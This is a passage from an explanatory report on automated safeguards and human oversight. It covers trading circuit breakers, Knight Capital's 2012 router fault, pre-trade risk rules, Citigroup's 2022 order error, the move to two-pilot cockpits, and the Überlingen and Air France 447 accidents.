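Starting in April 2013, exchanges replaced it with *limit up-limit down*, which blocks trades outside a moving price band on every US venue. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body drew up the plan, and the SEC approved it. Unlike CME's pause, this control was introduced after a disaster and required a regulator to make competing venues act together.

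The middle of the band is the average price of trades over the last five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% either way during the main part of the day. Suppose the average is $40:

- The lower limit is $40 × 0.95 = $38, and the upper limit is $40 × 1.05 = $42.
- An order to sell at any price can trade at $38 but not at $37.99, so it can't reach a stub quote at a penny.
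- If the lowest offer on any venue falls to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or if the sellers cancel.
- If neither happens in time, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes, and the exchange that lists it then holds an auction to restart trading.

The band moves with the average price. If the average falls to $39, the limits move to $37.05 and $40.95. The rule therefore slows a fall but doesn't set a minimum price, so a share can still lose half its value in a day if it falls gradually.

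### 24 August 2015

The rule had its hardest early test on 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had dropped sharply overnight, and many US shares opened late or far below their previous close. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities that day. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded products, a category made up mainly of ETFs. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell about 26%, although the index was down only about 5%.

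Halts could add to such disorder because of how dealers price ETFs. A dealer compares the fund's price with the value of the shares the fund holds, then buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. This normally keeps the two close together. If some of those shares have not opened or are halted, the dealer can't reliably calculate the fund's value or offset the risk of buying it. Many dealers then bid much less or stop bidding. The fund's price falls to its own limit and trading in it stops too, which creates the same difficulty for anyone using the fund to offset other risks.

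The staff's count of repeated halts is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't separate the harm done by the halts from the effect of heavy selling that would have happened anyway. The band prevented penny trades like those of 2010, but it worked on one security at a time, and an ETF's value depends on many. Firms' private limits had caused a similar problem five years earlier, and this time a common rule caused one, even though every venue applied it.

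In response, exchanges changed the rule so that they now wait for the listing exchange to restart trading in a halted security before they resume. The listing exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019.

### Later pauses and failures

CME has kept its automatic pauses and made some of them longer. The exchange imposed several ten-second pauses when overnight trading opened one day in December 2018, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). During the pauses, it accepted orders with a price limit but rejected those without one, including pieces of larger orders that algorithms had split up. CME claimed that this had prevented a steeper fall but offered no way to test that. For overnight trading in S&P 500 futures, CME Group's *Frequently Asked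 Questions* describes a two-minute pause if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, which gives people as well as computers some time to respond.

In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes price bands to US exchanges halted trading in about 40 securities. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appeared to lose more than 99% of their value, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades. Every trading venue relied on the same published bands, so a single error could affect all of them.

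In November 2025, CME halted its markets after the cooling failed at a CyrusOne data centre. investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025) reported that S&P 500 futures had not traded since 3:44 am London time. The pause rule played no part. But because all E-Mini trading took place on one platform, CME could stop the whole market for five seconds in 2010, and traders had no other venue for the contract in 2025. This time the exchange could not tell them when trading would resume.

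## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and automatic checks on orders

A trading pause takes effect after orders have reached the market, whereas a *pre-trade risk control* is an automatic limit applied while an order is still inside the broker's systems. US rules already required brokers to have such controls when, on 1 August 2012, a software fault at the brokerage firm Knight Capital sent the market millions of orders that no customer had placed. The faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

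Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm, describes the day in detail. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on one server

The fault was in a router, a program that sends orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight's router received a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm's systems and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had filled the parent. Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 at a time. After ten had traded, a running count would reach 1,000 and the router would stop.

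The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which used a count of executed shares to detect when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg's check for completed orders, and no one noticed because the function was not in use.

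In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE programme for retail investors' orders, starting on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's *flag*, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function handles an order. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

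On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order.

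Several ordinary lapses had to coincide for the loss to occur. If the count had worked, Power Peg would have filled each order and stopped. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the old code would probably have stayed idle on the server that the technician missed. The count had been broken for seven years, so a test of the new code alone would not have revealed the fault.

### What the staff could see and do

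Knight's staff had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30 am. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The incomplete installation had caused these emails, although they concerned a separate group of orders, meant for trading before the official opening. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who recognised the problem from the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix it.

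After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account". Knight used this account to hold several kinds of position temporarily, including trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account's total position, but nothing enforced it. The main monitoring screen, PMON, did not display the limit, so staff had to know it already. PMON also gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when volume was high and could not stop orders. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

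These people nominally had supervisory control of the router, but they were watching a delayed record of its trades. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the repair spread the fault to all eight servers.

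Removing the most recent change, a sensible first response to many software failures, made things worse here because the technicians did not yet know what the fault was. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty among plant operators.

### How quickly a limit would have acted

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others *short*, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. These figures give a rough idea of how soon an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router:

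- The final positions came to $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion.
- The faulty trading lasted 45 × 60 = 2,700 seconds.
- The positions therefore grew by an average of $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700, or about $2.5 million a second.
- At that rate, the account would have reached $2 million in about 0.8 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the account started empty, that it received all the unwanted positions, that they grew at a steady rate, and that a computer checked the total without delay. The true rate must have varied, since the fault began on one server and later spread to the others. But even if the positions grew at a tenth of the average rate at first, they would have reached the limit in about eight seconds.

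Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of its final positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000, and probably less, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it and a smaller position would have moved them less. In 37 stocks, the firm accounted for more than half of the trading volume during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%.

No person could have acted as fast as an automatic check. Even if someone had needed only one minute to notice the positions, work out that they were wrong and disconnect the router, Knight would have accumulated about $148 million of them in that time. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to this kind of failure.

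A $2 million limit might have been too tight for a firm of Knight's size. The account also held positions unrelated to any fault, and a needless stop would have interrupted a router that carried about 1% of US share trading. But even a $50 million limit would have tripped in about 20 seconds at the average rate, soon enough to avoid disaster. Knight also knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

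### A rule already in force

US regulators already required automatic checks on orders when Knight made its loss in 2012. The SEC had proposed the checks before the Flash Crash and adopted them in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011. Three industry groups asked for more time to build one of the controls, a limit on total exposure, and the SEC (2011) moved that deadline to 30 November. When Knight made its loss eight months after the new deadline, it still had no firm-wide limit that could block an order.

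The SEC was particularly worried about *naked access*, in which a broker let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity and made no checks of its own. Customers could trade faster and at lower cost. The broker was legally responsible for this trading but might not know it was happening. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrated the danger with an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

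Naked access fits the view that competition removes oversight, because a broker that checked orders would be slower than one that did not. Yet nearly everyone who commented on the proposed rule, including brokers, supported its aim. One likely reason is that a rule requiring every broker to make the same checks removes the disadvantage of being careful.

An order typically passes from a customer or trader to the broker's order system, then to a router and finally to an exchange. The rule requires controls at several points along this path:

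| Control | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital limit | Rejects orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Price and size limits | Reject orders outside set bounds, singly or over a short period | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Duplicate check | Rejects orders that appear to repeat earlier ones | Before the order reaches the exchange |
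| Regulatory checks | Reject orders that would break trading rules, such as a trading halt, or that involve securities the customer may not trade | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| Access control | Lets only approved people and accounts use the trading systems | Before anyone enters an order |
| Trade reports | Send details of each trade to surveillance staff immediately | After the trade |

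The price and size limits guard against human errors as well as software faults. In the SEC's example, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A computer that compares the order with the current market price can reject it at once.

The credit and capital limits were harder to design. Some firms wanted to count only completed trades, because active traders cancel most of their orders. The SEC refused, since a firm can build up a dangerous number of open orders before any of them trade. But it let brokers discount open orders according to how likely they were to trade. Suppose a customer has a $1 million limit and sends orders of $200,000 each. With no discount, the broker rejects the sixth order even if none of the first five has traded. If the broker estimates from its model that only a quarter of such orders trade, it can count each as $50,000, and the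 customer can have 20 open at once.

SEC staff interpreted the word "prevent" strictly in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). They rejected "chase and cancel" systems, which let a bad order through and immediately try to withdraw it, because the order might trade first. They accepted manual checks only for orders that people handle by hand from start to finish, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades in person. If any electronic system is involved in the trade, the checks have to be automatic.

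People still control the system through its settings. The broker decides what limits are appropriate and may raise a limit that has blocked an order if staff follow the firm's procedures and record the reason. Under the rule, the chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, advises firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance to test the controls periodically to support that certification.

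### Why Knight's checks missed the fault

Most of Knight's controls on erroneous orders came before the router. They correctly passed the 212 customer orders, which had no errors. The router then created the faulty orders, and Knight had no adequate check on its output. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. A price cap carried over from parent orders to child orders, but it did not apply to these 212, which Knight had received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction.

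Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they satisfied it. The department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend disaster drill to produce live price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate defective because a firm can have such processes without complying.

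Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that exchanges had already brought smaller cases. Nasdaq settled one with the broker Jefferies in December 2011, seven months before Knight's loss.

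The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the market, so the firm had a far stronger commercial reason than a legal one to control its router, but neither reason was enough. This is evidence against a simple version of the view that firms will pay for controllable machines to protect themselves. Knight's managers would surely have paid for an automatic limit if they had expected to lose $460 million without it, but nobody raised that possibility in their reviews.

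### European rules and kill switches

The European Union has required similar controls since January 2018, when its revised law on financial markets, MiFID II, took effect. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must also have a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a throttle on Knight's router would have addressed the fault directly, because the router was repeating the same task without end.

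The EU also requires a *kill switch*, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue where it trades. The US rule does not list one among its required controls, although the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect. A kill switch is valuable when other controls have failed, but a person usually has to decide to use it, which causes a delay that automatic limits avoid. It also cannot undo completed trades. If Knight's staff had used one after five minutes, the firm would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate.

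In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, Maria Clara Martins Pereira (2020) praises the structure of the EU regime but argues that it wrongly treats simpler execution algorithms as less risky and leaves them unregulated. An execution algorithm carries out a trade that someone has already decided on. Knight's loss supports her point about risk, since its router was filling customers' orders and had no trading strategy of its own. However, the EU rules would probably have covered the router, because they apply to software that sets the timing, price or quantity of orders with little human involvement, and Knight's router decided how to split orders.

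The UK kept comparable rules after leaving the EU. These rules emphasize the market as a whole more than the US rule does, requiring firms to prevent erroneous orders and any other malfunction that could contribute to disorderly trading. Their most public test came in 2022.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

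Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A *hard block* cancels the order, and the trader cannot override it. A *soft block* is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
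| Trading system does not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the amount intended, before the trader cancelled the rest. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

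The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but the soft blocks stopped none of it. A single window listed 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Reading the whole list at five seconds a line would have taken almost an hour, but the trader was able to dismiss all the soft-block warnings at once and did so. One of them was meant to flag baskets worth more than $100 million, but because a data feed was down, it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

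The same missing data had already misled the trader. The screen normally calculated the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index price. With no price available, the system used minus one instead, so the field showed minus 58 million, and the trader took this as confirmation of a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. The final confirmation window also gave a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, but the trader clicked "OK".

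This approval step failed even though it displayed the correct figure. One incident cannot establish how often soft warnings work, because regulators do not publish notices about errors that traders catch in time. Firms have a good reason to use soft warnings, since a hard block on every unusual order would stop legitimate business. But a soft warning relies on the judgement of the person who may have just made the mistake, and who has usually checked the order already and believes it is right.

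### Limits set too high, and monitors who missed the alerts

Citigroup's hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The limit for a single stock was $2 billion, 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell. The London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013. The New York limit was $4 billion, and the FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have cancelled the entire order.

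A limit set too high stops only the largest mistakes. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million under the market access rule because the firm had set some limits too high to be effective. One of them allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Reviewers who check only whether a firm has limits will miss this problem.

A limit that was reasonable when it was set can also become outdated. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. The higher threshold stayed in place after volatility eased, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error in 2022. The system suspended only eight orders during that error.

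Human monitoring did worse than the automatic controls. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and another desk was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. While European markets fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A second team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

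The trader found the error by chance at 9:07 while checking a junior colleague's work. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. At the incident's average selling rate, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in that time. A kill switch that works on the first attempt can evidently prevent large unintended sales, even when a person is slow to use it.

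The Citigroup trader had time to intervene only because the selling algorithm, unlike Knight's router, was designed to spread the order over the day. Citigroup had chosen this gradual method to get a better price, but the method also held back most of a mistaken order that had passed every earlier check.

People can also bypass a hard block without meaning to. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required matching orders to buy and sell. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff on the monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase but not the rejected sale. They split the purchase into two parts small enough to pass and sent the first, for 2 million shares, with no limit on price. Without the matching sale, this purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning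 and Citigroup lost $2.7 million, as the PRA recounts. The exchange's limit worked correctly, but the staff treated the rejection as a formatting problem because their screen did not link the two orders.

### Who paid after the Citigroup error

In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after discounts for settling. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of Knight's loss. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator.

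From 2018, the PRA repeatedly raised concerns about Citigroup's trading controls, and the firm's own auditors also found weaknesses. Citigroup fixed many of them before the 2022 error but had not added the missing basket limit. An independent reviewer later found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have exposed the gap, because the danger came from what one system would accept from another.

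Citigroup added a hard block to the London system for baskets over $4 billion on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. It had already cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. In 2024 the firm still planned to finish the remaining repairs by the end of 2025.

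## Airline cockpits: from five crew to two

Airlines also replaced people with machines to cut costs, but they took about half a century and have so far stopped at two pilots. A long flight in the 1940s might have had two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Equipment replaced the last three one at a time. The two remaining pilots supervise automation for most of the flight, and regulators still require both.

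### Three jobs and the machines that took them

| Job | What the person did | What took over | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanged messages with the ground, often in Morse code | Voice radio clear enough for pilots to use themselves | Mostly between the 1940s and the 1960s |
| Navigator | Worked out the aircraft's position from stars, charts and radio signals | Radar-based and then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own measured movements | Mostly in the 1960s and 1970s |
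| Flight engineer | Watched and adjusted the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure | Automatic control of these systems, and displays that report faults to the pilots | From 1965 on smaller jets, and in the 1980s on large ones |

Rules shaped the flight engineer's job as much as technology did. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the job to Pan American, which began carrying a mechanic in 1933 to make repairs in flight and at remote stops. In 1948, after a series of accidents with four-engine aircraft, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Airlines had objected that engineers were no longer needed on domestic routes.

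In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight limit for new designs and told manufacturers to justify crew size by workload. It certified the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Pilots' unions slowed the move to two-pilot crews. Federal arbitrators kept a third pilot on United Air Lines' 737s in 1970, and several other airlines followed United. When the Alaskan airline Wien cut its 737 crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and the dispute lasted until 1979. That year, United and Western were the only US airlines still flying the 737 with three pilots, twelve years after the FAA had approved it for two.

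### What the automation does on an ordinary flight

An *autopilot* moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach and hold targets such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. An *autothrottle* adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. The *flight management system* is a computer that stores the route and data on the aircraft's performance. It calculates where to turn, which speed is economical and when to start descending, and can send those targets to the autopilot.

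Before departure, the pilots enter the route and the aircraft's weight, then check the result. They normally take off by hand and engage the autopilot soon after. If a controller tells them to descend from 36,000 to 30,000 feet, one pilot sets 30,000 on a panel, and the autopilot lowers the nose and levels off at the new height. The flight management system then updates its estimates of fuel and arrival time.

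Neither system can judge whether the flight should go ahead as planned. The pilots decide how far to steer around a storm, whether a sick passenger justifies a diversion, and whether the runway is safe to use. They also make most landings by hand. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot, while the *pilot monitoring* handles the radio and checks the other's actions. The pilots have supervisory control of the aircraft's path and remain in the loop for decisions about where it should go.

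### The 1981 task force

The argument over crew size reached a crisis with the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 that the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later, President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to review the FAA's decision. Its chairman, John McLucas, was a former head of the FAA, and the other members came from NASA and the Air Force.

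The unions argued that a third person gave the crew spare capacity at busy times and helped look for other aircraft. They also thought that manufacturers overstated the reliability of automation. Manufacturers and airlines replied that two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as three-person crews, and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others. Individual pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

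The task force built its own database of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classed 74 of them as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
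| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better on the first three measures and worse on the fourth. They also flew shorter trips, averaging about 0.9 hours compared with 1.8 hours for three-person crews (each group's rate per departure divided by its rate per hour). Most accidents happen near airports, so McLucas and colleagues gave more weight to the rates per departure. Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which have little to do with the number of people in the cockpit.

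Some of the other evidence favoured a third crew member. In a set of voluntary reports about near-collisions that three-person crews had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. Two-person crews also appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. The task force declined to base a conclusion on these reports because they were unverified and many did not state the crew size.

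Measuring workload was just as difficult. Douglas had listed the crew's tasks and timed them, which measured physical actions but not mental effort. ALPA wanted the FAA to test two-person and three-person crews on the same realistic simulator flights. The task force accepted that the timing method missed mental effort but found no validated alternative that the FAA could have required.

On 2 July 1981 its members concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third would not be justified on safety grounds. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. They called the safety records of the two crew sizes "statistically indistinguishable" and also judged two-person crews "at least as safe". The second statement goes further than the first, because 74 crew-related accidents are too few to rule out a small difference.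 But two-person crews had by then made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, which is good evidence that removing the third person had not greatly reduced safety.

The task force proposed other measures to do some of the work the unions expected of a third crew member. It recommended shielding pilots from calls and conversations unrelated to flying and backed the FAA's plans for collision-avoidance equipment. The US Congress required that equipment on airliners only after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

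### Überlingen and the rule to follow the machine

The *traffic collision avoidance system* (TCAS) works independently of air traffic controllers. Each aircraft's computer uses radio signals to track nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision could occur. If two equipped aircraft get too close, their computers coordinate their instructions, called *resolution advisories*, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

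On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, but at almost the same time a Swiss controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), which drew on early findings, reports that he repeated the order about half a minute before the collision, and that the crew acknowledged it and descended. The Boeing was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), records that the aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev had five people in its cockpit, including a navigator and a flight engineer, but the larger crew did not protect it from the contradictory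 orders.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to apply. International rules on responding to an advisory were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A guide for pilots described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably conclude that the controller's instructions took priority.

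Either source of instructions might have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev could have passed below it as the controller intended. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Crews therefore needed a common rule, and there were good reasons to put TCAS first. The computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres almost instantly, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew at a time, and this one could not see on his screen what TCAS had told either crew. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, reasoned that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it.

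In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The danger was already known from a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft. Eleven days after the Überlingen collision, Japan published its report on the 2001 incident and asked ICAO for the same change.

Pilots still fly the manoeuvre by hand on most aircraft, but the rule leaves them little discretion because they have no time to investigate which instruction is right. TCAS takes over decisions from controllers and pilots only when there are seconds, rather than minutes, to make them.

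### Air France 447

TCAS takes a decision away from people in an emergency, whereas the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 returned control to two surprised pilots. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic at night, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It carried three pilots because the flight was long, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the autopilot returned control.

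Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work with inconsistent readings and disconnected. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose. |
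| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot flying selects full power and again raises the nose. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops after 54 seconds, with the aircraft at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
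| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings become valid again and the stall warning restarts. |
| 2:14:17 | Warnings sound that the aircraft is close to the surface. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

A wing *stalls* when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot flying mostly raised it. The aircraft's computers would normally have prevented the stall, but when the speed readings failed, they switched to a mode without that protection. Within seconds, the pilots had lost this safeguard, the autopilot and the automatic thrust.

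The stall warning then misled them. It stopped when the stall was at its worst, because the aircraft was flying so slowly that the computers treated its speed readings as invalid. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot relying on the alarm could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The sequence lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds, but the best chance to prevent the crash came in the first minute. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and a crew that kept the aircraft's attitude and power roughly constant could probably have waited for it to recover. The BEA found that the pilots did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it and never identified the stall. FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* quotes the BEA attributing the excessive control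 movements to startle. The BEA also said that a lack of training in high-altitude handling had made the problem worse. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wing and the air, and that European regulators had known about icing of the probes but had decided not to make airlines replace them.

This was the failed handback that Bainbridge had described in 1983. It also shows the limits of a second pilot as a safeguard. The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend, but the corrections were too small. He then briefly took control, and the pilot flying took it back without saying so, which shows that two people can lose track of who is flying when the automation stops without warning. Still, a lone pilot who made the same mistake would have had nobody to point out the climb.

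### One pilot in cruise, or throughout

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider two ways of using fewer pilots. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls, but some of those flights might need only two pilots under this arrangement. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly the whole trip.

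The motive is often economic, according to a report described by the Flight Safety Foundation. Airlines would spend less on pilots and need to recruit and train fewer of them. The manufacturers argue that existing automation already allows long periods with one pilot, and that new equipment and training could make this as safe as flying with two. There is a precedent in *controlled rest*, which already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise.

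The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to test that claim. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined a survey of pilots with experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, where one pilot rested for up to two and a half hours. They identified three main problems:

- **Incapacitation.** A pilot who falls ill or dozes off needs someone to notice. In an older simulator study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to recognise subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no equipment that could detect the same range of symptoms as well. In one of their own experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
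- **Cross-checking.** A second pilot catches slips and poor decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.
- **Sleep inertia.** People think less clearly for a while after waking, for up to 35 minutes according to earlier research. In an emergency, a resting pilot may be tempted to take part in decisions too soon.

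These problems compound one another. If the pilot at the controls collapses, the aircraft may have to fly safely on its own until the other pilot is fully awake and understands the situation. Air France 447's captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and that was too late. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has roughly 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. To solve all these problems, a manufacturer would have to build an aircraft that can fly safely for half an hour without any pilot, which is much harder than reducing a pilot's workload.

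In one favourable result, crews handled a simulated engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Rutten and colleagues concluded that the manufacturers' proposal could not currently be shown to be as safe as a crew of two, which is a weaker claim than saying it is dangerous. Some experiments had few participants, and the researchers could not assess the systems the manufacturers planned to use because the manufacturers had not disclosed the details.

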